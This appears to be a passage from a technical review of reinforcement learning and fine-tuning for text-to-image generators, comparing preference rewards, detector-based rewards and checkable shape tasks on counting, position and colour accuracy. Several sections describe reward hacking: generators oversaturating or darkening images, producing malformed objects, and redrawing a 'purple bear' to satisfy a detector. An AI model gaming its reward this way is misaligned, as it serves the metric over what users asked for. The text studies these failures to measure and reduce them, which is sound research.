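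Su and colleagues trained without classifier-free guidance, so their results need more careful interpretation. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium normally depends on guidance and scores only about 24% on GenEval without it. The model trained on preferences alone was therefore probably still more accurate after 50 iterations than at the start, despite losing about seven points since iteration 10. One possible reason is that training first supplied some of what guidance normally adds, then began to increase the reward in ways that reduced accuracy. Even with CrossPairs, the model's score of 61.5% is no better than that of the ordinary base model with guidance.

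Their two reward models both predicted 66.3% of people's choices correctly on the ImageReward test set, and the generators trained on them had the same aesthetic score, 6.42. Yet the generators differed by more than 20 points on GenEval. How well a reward model predicts people's choices therefore doesn't show how training on it will affect a generator's accuracy.

When the experiment was repeated with SANA, another open generator, training on preferences alone did not improve its GenEval score, while the reward with CrossPairs brought it to about 56%. On T2I-CompBench, the advantage of CrossPairs was largest for numbers and spatial relations, the skills that most of the added captions were meant to teach.

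### Comparing images in pairs

Wang and colleagues designed Pref-GRPO to counter the illusory advantage that GRPO gives to images with slightly higher scores. They saw two forms of reward hacking in their experiments. When they trained on HPS v2, the reward kept rising, but the pictures became badly oversaturated from around step 160. Training on UnifiedReward made the pictures unnaturally dark.

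Pref-GRPO replaces the score with a win rate. A vision-language model called UnifiedReward-Think compares every pair of images in a group of G, and the reward for image i is

w_i = (number of other images that i beats) / (G − 1)

Suppose the group has eight images and the model ranks them without contradictions. The best image wins all seven of its comparisons and gets a reward of 1, the next gets 6/7, and so on down to 0. GRPO then normalises these rewards as usual, which gives the best image an advantage of +1.53.

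With win rates, the best of eight images gets +1.53 whether it wins narrowly or by a wide margin, so GRPO can still magnify trivial differences. But win rates do limit how much a single extreme image can gain. Ordinary GRPO gives an image up to +2.65 if it scores much higher than seven near-equal ones. The limit could help against oversaturation, because making a winning picture even more colourful brings no further reward. It also reduces the credit for a rare success. If only one of eight images shows the right number of objects, that image would get +2.65 from a right-or-wrong reward but at most +1.53 from win rates.

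The researchers converted UnifiedReward's ordinary scores into win rates to separate the effect of win rates from that of the new judge. They tested the results on UniGenBench, their own benchmark of 600 prompts, each with one to five requirements. Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether an image meets each requirement, and its results matched the majority of five people in 83% of 400 sampled cases.

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval, as reported |
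|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| UnifiedReward scores converted to win rates | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.5 | 70.5 |

Switching to win rates added 0.7 points on UniGenBench, and switching to the judge that compares images directly added another 5.1, so most of the accuracy gain came from the better judge. The paper describes relative comparison as the key to stable training, which fits its finding that win rates alone reduced the darkening.

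UniGenBench also scores layout, which covers arrangements in two and three dimensions. Pref-GRPO raised this score from 71.8 to 77.6, while training on HPS v2 scores lowered it to 67.9. Quantity is part of the broader attribute score, which Pref-GRPO raised from 67.8 to 75.0, but the paper doesn't give separate quantity results for the trained models. The training prompts came from the same procedure as UniGenBench's test prompts, so GenEval is a better test of whether the improvement carries over to other prompts.

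Reversing 10% of the comparisons at random lowered Pref-GRPO's GenEval score only from 70.5 to 70.1. Comparing pairs is slower than scoring single images, but for groups of eight it added only 4 seconds per training step (7 instead of 3).

### How generators exploit different rewards

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared what generators learn to exploit under different rewards. They used Janus-Pro, which builds an image piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence, instead of removing noise. They trained a small version with 1 billion weights and a larger one with 7 billion, using four reward settings:

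- **HPS**, the preference reward.
- **GDino**, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present and arranged correctly.
- **ORM**, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.
- **HPS and GDino** together.

Each reward mainly improved scores of its own kind. In the small model, training on HPS raised the HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered the GDino and ORM scores. The pictures had vivid backgrounds and unrealistic colours, and the model's scores began to collapse after about 1,200 training steps. Training on GDino or ORM had the opposite effect. The pictures were simple scenes centred on the requested objects, and they scored lower for aesthetics and image quality.

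Combining HPS with GDino made training more stable and moderately improved both scores. It did not remove the oversaturated colours, and the researchers concluded that HPS still dominated the training.

All four settings also produced malformed objects, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether the rewards could detect such errors, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images, each with a clean and a malformed image for the same prompt. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, and the aesthetic predictor did so in 42%. GDino gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, presumably because a malformed object can still be recognisable. For "a photo of a bird above a scissors", for example, GDino gave both images the maximum score, while HPS scored the malformed one higher.

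The researchers' remedy, ArtifactReward, asks Qwen2.5-VL 7B whether an image contains unrealistic errors and uses the probability of "no" as the reward:

reward = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

They improved the question put to the model and left its weights unchanged. An automatic procedure started with a simple question and rewrote it to prevent mistakes the model had made in judging images. This required only about 200 labelled images. The final version includes instructions to look for faults such as odd lighting and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate artistic styles. With it, the model picked out the clean image in 80% of the pairs.

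The next table shows how adding ArtifactReward to each setting affected scores on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates how well images match prompts that often require some knowledge. For example, an image for the prompt about the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival should show mooncakes.

| Reward | Match, small model | Realism, small model | Match, large model | Realism, large model |
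|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.434 | 0.547 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.416 | 0.475 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.426 | 0.661 |
| GDino | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.445 | 0.517 |
| GDino + ArtifactReward | 0.315 | 0.555 | 0.447 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.442 | 0.580 |
| ORM + ArtifactReward | 0.334 | 0.560 | 0.467 | 0.636 |
| HPS + GDino | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.478 | 0.570 |
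| HPS + GDino + ArtifactReward | 0.334 | 0.577 | 0.478 | 0.647 |

ArtifactReward made the pictures more realistic in every setting, but it had less effect on how well they matched the prompt. In the large model, training on HPS made the pictures match the prompt less closely, and adding ArtifactReward recovered only about half of the loss. This is understandable because ArtifactReward evaluates only the image, so a flawless picture of five cups would pass even if the prompt specified four.

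Training on HPS improved text-image match in the small model and worsened it in the large one. The difference was similar on a second benchmark, where the match score barely changed in the small model (0.506 to 0.507) and fell in the large one (0.542 to 0.521). One possible explanation is that the small model's pictures were so poor that almost any improvement in quality made their content easier to recognise. The large model would have benefited less from this, and it had more accuracy to lose. This is a guess based on only two model sizes.

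### Whether preference scores also reward fidelity

A defender of preference rewards could object that they were meant to measure more than beauty. Liu and colleagues describe PickScore as covering both prompt match and visual quality. People notice when a picture lacks something they asked for, so a model trained on their choices should learn to reward some fidelity to the prompt.

The FLUX.1-dev results support this for some instructions. UnifiedReward raised the share of images with each object in its own colour by about seven points and the share with both objects by three. Accuracy rose by less than one point for counting and less than three for position. Preference training seems to help most when the error is easy to see, such as a missing object or a wrong colour. People and the models trained on their choices are more likely to miss a wrong count, such as one giraffe too many.

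The defence doesn't hold for HPS v2, even for colours. Training on it lowered the share of images with each object in its own colour from 42% to 35%. The fall in correct counts is what we would expect if correct images scored about 0.4β lower than wrong ones on balance. This estimate is rough, because it treats all the counting prompts as one and assumes that training reached its optimum, but it suggests that the fall came from a fairly small bias against correct images.

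More training on a preference reward can also weaken the match between image and prompt. *E-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared six versions of GRPO that trained FLUX.1-dev on HPS alone. All six raised the HPS score, from 0.311 to between 0.353 and 0.391, and lowered the CLIP score, from 0.388 to between 0.355 and 0.375. The versions with the largest gains in HPS had the lowest CLIP scores. Zhang and colleagues left out the KL penalty, which would have helped keep the generator close to the base model.

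With CLIP added to the reward, the five existing methods kept their CLIP scores between 0.384 and 0.400, but most gained less on HPS. *DanceGRPO* (2025) reports the same trade-off, with the addition of CLIP lowering the HPS score but making the pictures look more natural. CLIP is poor at detecting wrong counts and positions, so its scores mostly reflect whether a picture shows the right general subject. They are still evidence that a higher preference score does not necessarily mean a closer match with the prompt.

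Separate judgements of fidelity and aesthetic quality would make the objection easier to test. The dataset for *HPSv3++* (2026), a successor to HPSv3, contains 95,000 pairs labelled for how well they follow the prompt and 117,000 labelled for aesthetic quality. With such data, developers can reward fidelity without also rewarding attractive lighting. But the fidelity label covers everything in the prompt, so a wrong number of cups could still have little effect on it.

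### When accuracy was not measured

Some experiments show only that the reward rose or that the pictures looked better. *HPSv3* compares four preference rewards by training Stable Diffusion 1.4 on each for 300 iterations and showing sample pictures. It reports less reward hacking with the HPSv3 reward than with the others. That may be true of colours and textures, but a few samples can't show whether the generator became better or worse at counting.

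The evidence on DPO has the same gap. Liu and colleagues compared Flow-GRPO with several other methods on the PickScore task, including supervised fine-tuning and DPO. DPO worked better when the generator kept producing new images for training, and Flow-GRPO did best. But the comparison tracks only how efficiently each method raises PickScore, and a less efficient method might do less damage to accuracy.

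An experiment that doesn't report accuracy may still have changed it. Flow-GRPO's PickScore experiment looked harmless on every measure in its results table, but the released model had lost nine points on GenEval.

There is almost no evidence about plain images, because GenEval, T2I-CompBench and UniGenBench don't test whether a generator can produce a flat colour. Su and colleagues show one relevant example, in which they prompted a generator trained on HPSv3 for a flat vector illustration of a logo on a white background, and it produced a photorealistic portrait on a black background.

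## Experiments that train on automatically checked counts and positions

Training on preference scores raised or lowered counting and position accuracy by a few points. Training with rewards that directly check counts or positions has produced much larger gains. The main evidence comes from Flow-GRPO's training on GenEval-style prompts in 2025 and from an experiment with coloured shapes in September 2026.

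### The GenEval run

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts from GenEval's templates, with rewards based on GenEval's object detector. They removed the test prompts from the training set, along with versions that differed only in the order of the objects. Of every 17 training prompts, seven specified a position, five a number, three a colour for each of two objects, one a single colour, and one just two objects. The researchers chose these proportions according to how well the base model did in each category.

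The table shows the percentage of correct images. For the last two columns, the training prompts used 60 types of object and the test prompts used 20 others.

| Category | Base model | After training | Base model, new objects | After training, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 98 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Two objects | 78 | 99 | 73 | 94 |
| Counting | 50 | 95 | 53 | 86 |
| Colours | 81 | 92 | 87 | 97 |
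| Position | 24 | 99 | 26 | 84 |
| Attribute binding | 52 | 86 | 47 | 77 |
| Overall | 63 | 95 | 64 | 90 |

Counting accuracy rose from 50% to 95% and position accuracy from 24% to 99%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best of the other systems the paper compared, scored 84% overall, 85% on counting and 75% on position.

The same detector provided the reward and scored the test, so the model could have gained some points by producing images that suit the detector. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) rescored the released model under a stricter rule that counts any extra copy of a requested object as an error. Its accuracy still rose from 51% to 91%, but this check used the same detector. Bhatnagar's study provides stronger evidence because people judged the images. They accepted 92% of images from a model trained this way for position prompts and about 76% for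 the others. The large gain on position is therefore real, but accuracy on other instructions may be lower than GenEval scores suggest.

One of Zhang and Liu's examples shows how a generator can adapt to the detector. For "a purple bear", the base model draws a purple toy, which the detector labels a teddy bear and rejects. The model still draws the toy when trained with a KL penalty, but without the penalty it learns to draw the kind of bear that the detector accepts.

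The test prompts also closely resemble the training prompts. GenEval's 80 object types and three numbers allow only 240 counting prompts. The test contains 80 of them, and Zhang and Liu report that training used 160, which is all the rest. A model tested on "four giraffes" had therefore usually been trained on "two giraffes" or "three giraffes".

### New objects, numbers and wording

The model also improved on objects that were absent from the training prompts, which shows that it did not simply memorise how to draw what those prompts described. Counting accuracy for these new objects rose by 33 points, compared with 45 in the main run, and position accuracy rose by 58 points, compared with 75.

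Liu and colleagues also asked the model for five or six objects after training it on two to four. Accuracy rose from 13% to 48%. The odds of success rose by a factor of about 6, compared with 19 for the numbers used in training. The training partly carried over to slightly larger numbers, but the model still got more than half of these pictures wrong. The benefit probably doesn't extend much further, since Yue and Vance found that two models trained with rewards on small counts were no better than the base model at following requests for 12 to 30 objects.

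On the more varied prompts of *T2I-CompBench++*, the model trained on GenEval-style prompts improved in most categories:

| T2I-CompBench++ category | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 0.593 | 0.675 |
| Positions in two dimensions | 0.285 | 0.545 |
| Positions in depth | 0.374 | 0.447 |
| Colour | 0.799 | 0.838 |
| Shape | 0.567 | 0.613 |
| Texture | 0.734 | 0.724 |

The score for two-dimensional positions almost doubled, but the score for numbers rose by only 0.08. The near-perfect counting on GenEval therefore depends partly on how similar its prompts are to the training prompts.

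Position skills also seem to develop gradually from practice with particular objects. Zhang and Liu ran their own training with 20 object types held out. After up to 26,000 images, the gain was about the same as from giving the base model one extra try. After 44,000 to 78,000 images for position prompts, the model began to solve prompts that the base model had never solved. This happened first for prompts whose two objects had both appeared in training, and more slowly for the others.

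### Better odds or a new ability

If a base model already draws four giraffes in half of its pictures, training may only make it do so more reliably. Zhang and Liu tested this by generating 32 images for each GenEval prompt from the base model and the released Flow-GRPO model, with the same starting noise. They then calculated how many tries give the base model the same chance of at least one correct image as the trained model has in a single try. The table uses their stricter rule.

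| Category | Base model, one try | Base model, 32 tries | Trained model, one try | Tries the base model needs to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 84% | 100% | 98% | 4 |
| Two objects | 50% | 99% | 95% | 10 |
| Counting | 55% | 99% | 94% | 8 |
| Colours | 71% | 96% | 89% | 5 |
| Position | 16% | 69% | 94% | more than 128 |
| Attribute binding | 37% | 90% | 79% | 8 |

The base model could already produce counts of two to four, but not consistently. A user could get a similar result without training by generating eight images with the base model and using the detector to pick one. This method recovers about 90% of the gain from training across the five categories other than position, but only 41% for position.

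The base model failed all 32 tries at each of 31 of the 100 position prompts, but the trained model solved those prompts 93% of the time on average. These were ordinary prompts, such as "a cup left of an umbrella". Zhang and Liu generated 128 images for each of them from the base model and found both objects in 28% of the images. Only 5% of the images with both objects had the requested arrangement. The base model could therefore produce the correct arrangement, but it did so in only 56 of 3,968 images, or about 1.4%.

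A success rate of 1.4% gives a reward enough to reinforce, but the trained model's success rate on a position prompt hardly depended on how often the base model had succeeded. Prompts that the base model solved 0, 1–2, 3–8 and 9–16 times in 32 all ended with success rates between 91% and 97%. In the other categories, prompts that started lower also ended lower. Zhang and Liu think that the position failures all occur because the base model makes little use of words like "left of" when it arranges objects, so an update that teaches it to use those words on one prompt also helps with many others. The results fit this explanation well, but they don't show where in the network the change occurs.

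### The cost in image quality

This reward does not measure the rest of the picture, so Liu and colleagues trained the model with and without the KL penalty and compared image quality on DrawBench.

| | Base model | Trained with KL penalty | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 63% | 95% | 95% |
| Aesthetic score | 5.39 | 5.25 | 4.93 |
| DeQA (freedom from distortion and damage) | 4.07 | 4.01 | 2.77 |
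| ImageReward | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| PickScore | 22.34 | 22.37 | 21.16 |

Without the penalty, the model reached the same accuracy but its pictures became much worse. With the penalty, the aesthetic score fell slightly and ImageReward rose, perhaps because ImageReward partly measures how well a picture matches the prompt. This training made the pictures far more accurate and slightly less attractive, the opposite of what happened when the same researchers trained on PickScore.

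In *dFlowGRPO*, Wan, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) showed that the same approach works on FUDOKI, a very different kind of generator that assembles a picture from 576 pieces chosen from a fixed vocabulary. Training raised its GenEval score from 61% to 93%, both measured without classifier-free guidance. The untrained model scores 77% with guidance, so a fairer estimate of the gain is 16 points. Training runs with and without a KL penalty both reached 93%, and the penalty again improved most of the other scores.

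Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some prompts still led to reward hacking despite the penalty. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) reports that Flow-GRPO training could reduce image quality and instruction following while the trained score rose. In one case, a model rewarded for correct lettering stopped producing varied scenes and largely ignored the rest of the prompt. The paper changes how GRPO clips its updates and reports better image quality at similar reward levels.

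### Other ways to use the same reward

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, reward-weighted regression and DPO on the GenEval task. Every method received the same number of images for each prompt, scored by the same reward. Supervised fine-tuning trained only on the highest-scoring image for each prompt, while reward-weighted regression trained on all the images, giving more weight to those with higher rewards.

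The researchers tested the three alternatives to GRPO with images from both a fixed copy of the base model and a copy that they updated every 40 steps. GRPO did best by a clear margin, followed by DPO with updated images. Fine-tuning improved over time, but reward-weighted regression did not. The paper shows these results only as learning curves, so the exact differences are unclear. The comparison also provides little evidence about fine-tuning on correct pictures from an outside source, because the generator could learn only from its own best attempts.

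Later methods reach similar GenEval scores with less compute. *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (2026) reports 97% after 270 training steps, compared with more than 5,000 for Flow-GRPO, although a step may not take the same amount of compute in both methods. *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports 96%, with 98% on counting and 99% on position. *Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching* (2026) trained a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that makes a picture in four steps instead of 40. This version scores 94% overall and 95% on counting, but 87% on position. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) reached 87% after 400 GPU hours, with 89% on counting and 73% on position.

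The effect on image quality varies between methods. *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* reports that its own method raised ImageReward from 0.82 to 1.19 while training on GenEval. In the same comparison, the DiffusionNFT method reached 95% on GenEval, but its ImageReward fell to 0.30. A generator can become both more accurate and more attractive when training rewards both. When *DiffusionNFT* (2025) trained on several rewards together, the model scored 94% on GenEval and its aesthetic score rose from 5.36 to 6.01. *V-GRPO* (2026), which also combined rewards, reports 91% on GenEval and an aesthetic score of 6.02.

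GenEval scores this close to 100% leave little room for methods to differ. GenEval 2 is harder and leaves more. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on several rewards, including GenEval 2. The model scored 39.9 out of 100 on that benchmark after training with Flow-GRPO and 48.1 with the paper's own method.

### Tasks that always have a solution

To avoid the errors of detectors and vision-language models, Li and colleagues, who built VVRBench, trained on coloured shapes that ordinary code can check.

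Random combinations of requirements can be impossible to draw. Suppose a prompt asks for A to contain B, B to contain C, and C to contain A. Any two of these are possible together, but not all three. The researchers avoid such prompts by creating the scene before the instruction:

1. A program places groups of shapes on a plain background, with random colours, sizes and positions.
2. It lists the requirements from its library that the scene meets, such as "more circles than squares".
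3. It selects some of them for the task.
4. It turns the selection into a prompt with ready-made phrases.

Every requirement in a prompt is true of the same scene, so at least one picture can satisfy the whole prompt. One scene in the paper has three cyan circles, two yellow squares and two pink triangles. The longest prompt made from it asks for the triangles to be in one row, the circles not to be in one row, and the numbers of squares and triangles to be equal. It omits the number of squares because the number of triangles already determines it.

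The program then draws the original scene and runs the checking code on the picture. The code must accept the picture for the original task and reject it after the program changes one requirement. All 10,000 VVRBench tasks passed both tests.

To control difficulty, the researchers give each task a complexity score. A group of n objects adds 1 + log₂ n for each of its colour, shape and number, and most relations add 1 + log₂ N, where N is the number of objects they compare. For one purple circle below one yellow square, the circle and the square each add 3 and the relation adds 2, for a total of 8. Scores in VVRBench range from 3 to 48.

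### How the code checks a picture

The code takes the median colour along the picture's border as the background. It sorts the sufficiently colourful pixels that stand out from the background into eight hue ranges, then removes isolated specks and fills small holes. Each connected patch of one colour becomes a candidate object. Its proportions, its outline and the share of its bounding box that it fills determine whether it counts as a circle, square or triangle. If a patch is about three times as large as a single object, the code can count it as three touching objects. A separate function then checks each requirement.

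The code always gives the same answer for the same picture, but its answers depend on human decisions, such as where red ends and pink begins. Li and colleagues used 3,947 human judgements to set these boundaries. They then asked annotators to judge one requirement in each of 512 generated images without seeing the code's result. The code matched 89.4% of the 508 clear judgements. After the researchers used this audit to adjust the code, it matched 94.7% of the same judgements, though agreement on new images would probably be somewhat lower. Some of the audited images came from models trained on earlier versions of the reward.

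### Full and partial credit

VVRBench's all-or-nothing score would be a poor training reward for hard tasks. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium solves only 0.05% of tasks with complexity from 26 to 31, so about 1.2% of groups of 24 images would contain a correct picture.

Li and colleagues therefore trained on a reward with partial credit:

reward = ψ · (0.55 · objects + 0.15 · relations + 0.15 · forbidden content + 0.10 · surplus shapes + 0.05 · background)

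Each term in brackets is a score from 0 to 1. The objects term combines number, shape, layout and size. Partial credit for a number works as in Flow-GRPO. For "left of", the score rises from 0 to 1 as the distance between the groups approaches the required margin.

The factor ψ prevents a generator from earning most of the reward when its images fail one difficult requirement. It is the product of four penalties, including 0.10 + 0.90 · (number score) and 0.25 + 0.75 · (relation score). The table applies the formula to "four red circles left of two blue squares", assuming everything not mentioned is correct.

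| Picture | Exact score | Sum in brackets | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One circle missing | 0 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Circles on the wrong side | 0 | 0.85 | 0.21 |

Without ψ, a picture with the groups on the wrong sides would lose only 0.15, so training would do little to teach the generator "left of".

The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO for 3,000 updates, using 2.3 million generated images per model. They normalised by the standard deviation of the whole batch, rather than that of each prompt's group as is usual. This should make training less likely to magnify tiny differences between nearly equal images.

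### Results on coloured shapes

One model trained on easy tasks, with a complexity of at most 20 and no more than one type of requirement beyond colour, shape and number. Another trained on tasks that matched VVRBench's mix of difficulty and requirements. Neither training set contained the test tasks.

Other models served as controls. One was trained on GenEval 2, another on accurate lettering, and a third on five rewards in equal shares: GenEval, GenEval 2, lettering, PickScore and UnifiedReward. The table shows the percentage of VVRBench tasks each model solved.

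| Training | All tasks | Complexity 3–16 | 16–21 | 21–26 | 26–31 | 31–48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.8 | 12.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Lettering | 3.6 | 15.4 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| GenEval 2 | 3.9 | 15.4 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Five rewards | 4.8 | 19.2 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Five rewards and easy shapes | 15.8 | 45.1 | 21.7 | 7.7 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| GenEval 2 and easy shapes | 21.8 | 54.5 | 32.1 | 14.1 | 6.4 | 1.1 |
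| Easy shapes | 28.3 | 67.7 | 45.5 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| Matched shapes | 46.6 | 67.7 | 59.2 | 45.6 | 38.4 | 21.8 |

The controls received the same amount of reinforcement learning. Training on GenEval 2 raised the model's score on that test from 0.237 to 0.454, but the model scored only 3.9% on VVRBench. Training on five rewards raised the GenEval score from 61.6% to 73.9%, but the model solved only 4.8% of the VVRBench tasks. The large gains therefore came from the shape tasks and not from reinforcement learning in general. A generator can also get much better at counting animals and placing benches while still failing at almost every precise arrangement of circles and squares.

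Part of the difference may come from how VVRBench scores its tasks. Its prompts also require a plain background and no extra objects, and one mistake fails the whole picture, so the control models may have become better at individual counts without passing many more tasks. Li and colleagues didn't test a model trained on GenEval alone, such as the one that reached 95%, so the controls don't show how that model would do.

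Training on easy tasks helped with harder ones. Accuracy rose by 17.2, 8.3 and 1.4 points in the three highest ranges, where every task was more complex than anything in the easy set. The main remaining difficulty was meeting many requirements at once. On the hardest tasks, the model trained on easy shapes had an average partial score of 0.87 for numbers but got every number right in only 15% of pictures. Training on matched tasks raised these figures to 0.97 and 48%. For relations, the partial score rose from 0.57 to 0.85, and the share of pictures with every relation right rose from 13% to 41%.

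The base model solved none of the roughly 2,000 hardest tasks, while the model trained on matched shapes solved 21.8% of them. This is one of the clearest signs that reinforcement learning can do more than repeat complete successes. Mroueh proved that a success rate of zero stays at zero, but the proof applies to a right-or-wrong reward on a single prompt. The trained model here could learn from partial successes and from easier prompts. Even before training, the average partial score for its numbers on the hardest tasks was 0.61.

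### From shapes to ordinary prompts

The table compares the models on prompts about everyday objects and scenes, because skill with circles and squares is of limited use if it does not carry over to them.

| Measure | Base model | Easy shapes | Matched shapes | GenEval 2 | GenEval 2 and easy shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 61.6% | 72.9% | 70.9% | 68.8% | 71.8% |
| GenEval 2 | 0.237 | 0.268 | 0.360 | 0.454 | 0.478 |
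| Lettering accuracy | 0.476 | 0.587 | 0.536 | 0.501 | 0.532 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.52 | 5.48 | 5.47 | 5.52 | 5.53 |
| HPS v2.1 | 0.300 | 0.294 | 0.291 | 0.297 | 0.302 |
| ImageReward | 0.93 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.16 |

Training on easy shapes raised the GenEval score from 61.6% to 72.9%. The resulting model also scored higher than one trained on GenEval 2, whose prompts name real objects. It led by 15.0 points on positions, 10.3 on counting, and 2.5 on matching colours to objects. The paper doesn't give the gains on these three skills over the base model.

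Training on easy shapes raised the GenEval 2 score by only 0.031 on a test of 80 prompts. Training on matched shapes raised it by 0.123, perhaps because those tasks, like the test, combine many requirements. Neither kind of training came near the 95% that Flow-GRPO reached on GenEval by training on GenEval's own templates.

Training on shapes also slightly changed the style of ordinary pictures. In one example, the model drew a vase as a flat shape without shading, which is consistent with the small drops in the aesthetic score and HPS v2.1. However, the newer HPSv3 score rose from 7.69 to 8.28.

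People generally preferred pictures from the model trained on easy shapes to those from the base model. Three annotators compared the pictures without knowing which model had made them. On 160 prompts unrelated to the shape tasks, the trained model won 71.6% of the comparisons (95% interval 66% to 77%), with ties counted as half a win. It won 75% on DrawBench prompts and 63% on GenEval prompts. The annotators chose the picture they preferred for the prompt, so the result doesn't show how much they cared about accuracy and how much about appearance. It does suggest that the trained model's slightly flatter style didn't outweigh its other improvements.

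The model trained on both shape tasks and GenEval 2 brought back the shading in the vase example and had the best GenEval 2 score among the models with easy shapes. People preferred it to the model trained on GenEval 2 alone in 58.6% of comparisons on the same kind of prompts. Adding shapes to the five-reward mixture raised the GenEval 2 score from 0.342 to 0.383, but lettering accuracy fell from 0.856 to 0.826 because fewer training prompts were left for lettering. The paper reports only one trained model for each mixture, and some differences between the mixtures are small enough that another training run could reverse them.

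All of these results come from one base model and one training algorithm. The tasks use eight colours, three flat shapes, plain backgrounds and exact counts up to ten, so they can't show whether the method would teach a generator to draw 25 cups. They also don't train the model to produce perfectly uniform colour. The code accepts a range of hues, and in one example it passed a textured crayon drawing under uneven light. A model could get a full score for a red square and still add the faint texture that would spoil a plain red image.

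## Experiments that train on correct examples and matched pairs

Reinforcement learning compares pictures that the generator makes, so it gets little training signal if none of them comes close to the request. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this limit, because it can use images from outside the generator. For example, a few lines of code can draw a perfectly flat red image to pair with the prompt for training.

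### Teaching five generators flat colours

Li and colleagues, who built the Violin benchmark, trained Qwen-Image, FLUX.1, SANA, Janus-Pro and OmniGen2 on prompts that give an exact colour code, such as #D9B451, and their images. They used 80% of the prompts and images for 3,000 steps of training and the other 20% for testing.

They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. If W is one of the network's weight matrices, the fine-tuned network uses

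W + (α / r) · B · A

where B has only r columns and A only r rows. If W is 3,000 by 3,000 and r is 16, as in this experiment, A and B together contain 96,000 numbers, compared with 9 million in W. This saves a lot of memory, but it also restricts what the network can learn.

The table gives errors on a scale from 0 to 1, before and after training. The average covers five errors, two of which appear in the other columns. Qwen-Image has two rows because the paper reports two different results for it.

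| Generator | Average error | Distance from the colour | Variation within the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro | 0.191 → 0.045 | 0.344 → 0.090 | 0.193 → 0.010 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.159 → 0.103 | 0.364 → 0.227 | 0.044 → 0.004 |
| SANA | 0.182 → 0.172 | 0.288 → 0.292 | 0.232 → 0.211 |
| OmniGen2 | 0.217 → 0.212 | 0.397 → 0.413 | 0.202 → 0.159 |
| Qwen-Image, compared with other models | 0.083 → 0.079 | 0.156 → 0.167 | 0.058 → 0.018 |
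| Qwen-Image, compared across prompt types | 0.083 → 0.048 | 0.156 → 0.093 | 0.058 → 0.023 |

The researchers call the gains limited, which is true of SANA and OmniGen2 but not of Janus-Pro, whose average error fell by 76%, or FLUX.1, whose average error fell by 35%. The paper reports both a 5% and a 42% fall for Qwen-Image, in rows that seem to describe the same task, and doesn't explain the discrepancy. The pictures became much flatter in both cases, but the colour got closer to the code in only one. The colour error also fluctuated during training, so the result may depend on when training stopped.

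Qwen-Image's average error also fell by between 24% and 45% on the other kinds of prompt, such as two or four blocks of colour. These are substantial improvements, but the colours are still far from exact. If the colour score is a fraction of the greatest possible distance (442 units), even the better Qwen-Image result is off by about 41 units, which most people would notice.

The pictures became more uniform in all five models, and in three of them most of the unwanted variation disappeared. If a preference for texture were deeply rooted in the architecture, as the researchers believe, a small correction to the weights would probably not remove it so easily. Producing the right colour seems harder, perhaps because the models have learned too little about what the codes mean.

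### Colours outside the training set

The single-colour data contain 3,020 pairs made from ten sentence templates, which suggests about 302 colours in ten wordings each. With a random split, nearly every colour in the test would also have appeared in training with a different wording. The results above therefore measure how well the models learned particular colours, and are only weak evidence of whether they learned to read the codes.

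Li and colleagues also tested new wordings and new hues, apparently with Qwen-Image:

| Test | Distance from the colour | Variation within the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.156 | 0.058 |
| Random split | 0.093 | 0.023 |
| New sentence templates | 0.095 | 0.048 |
| Purples left out of training | 0.127 | 0.023 |
| Half of all hues left out of training | 0.128 | 0.034 |

Pictures in the unseen purples were as uniform as those in the random split, but their colour accuracy improved less than half as much. This comparison is rough because the paper doesn't report the base model's error on purples alone.

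A colour code follows a simple rule, with two characters each for the amounts of red, green and blue. A generator that had learned this rule would do as well on new purples as on familiar greens. The researchers suspect that the models memorised colours instead, and the results at least partly support this.

### Learning from the generator's own successes

Fine-tuning can also use the generator's own pictures. An early method of this kind is GORS, which Huang and colleagues introduced with the original T2I-CompBench in 2023:

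1. The generator makes several images for each prompt.
2. An automatic scorer rates how well each image matches the prompt.
3. Training discards images that score below a threshold.
4. The generator trains on the rest, with each image's loss multiplied by its score.

GORS raised Stable Diffusion 2's score for spatial relations from 0.134 to 0.182. The researchers had used the same scorer to select the training images and test the result, so they repeated the experiment with a different scorer for selection, and the model still reached 0.173. People's ratings of how well the images matched the spatial prompts also rose, from about 1.7 to 2.3 out of 5. Position was still the weakest category.

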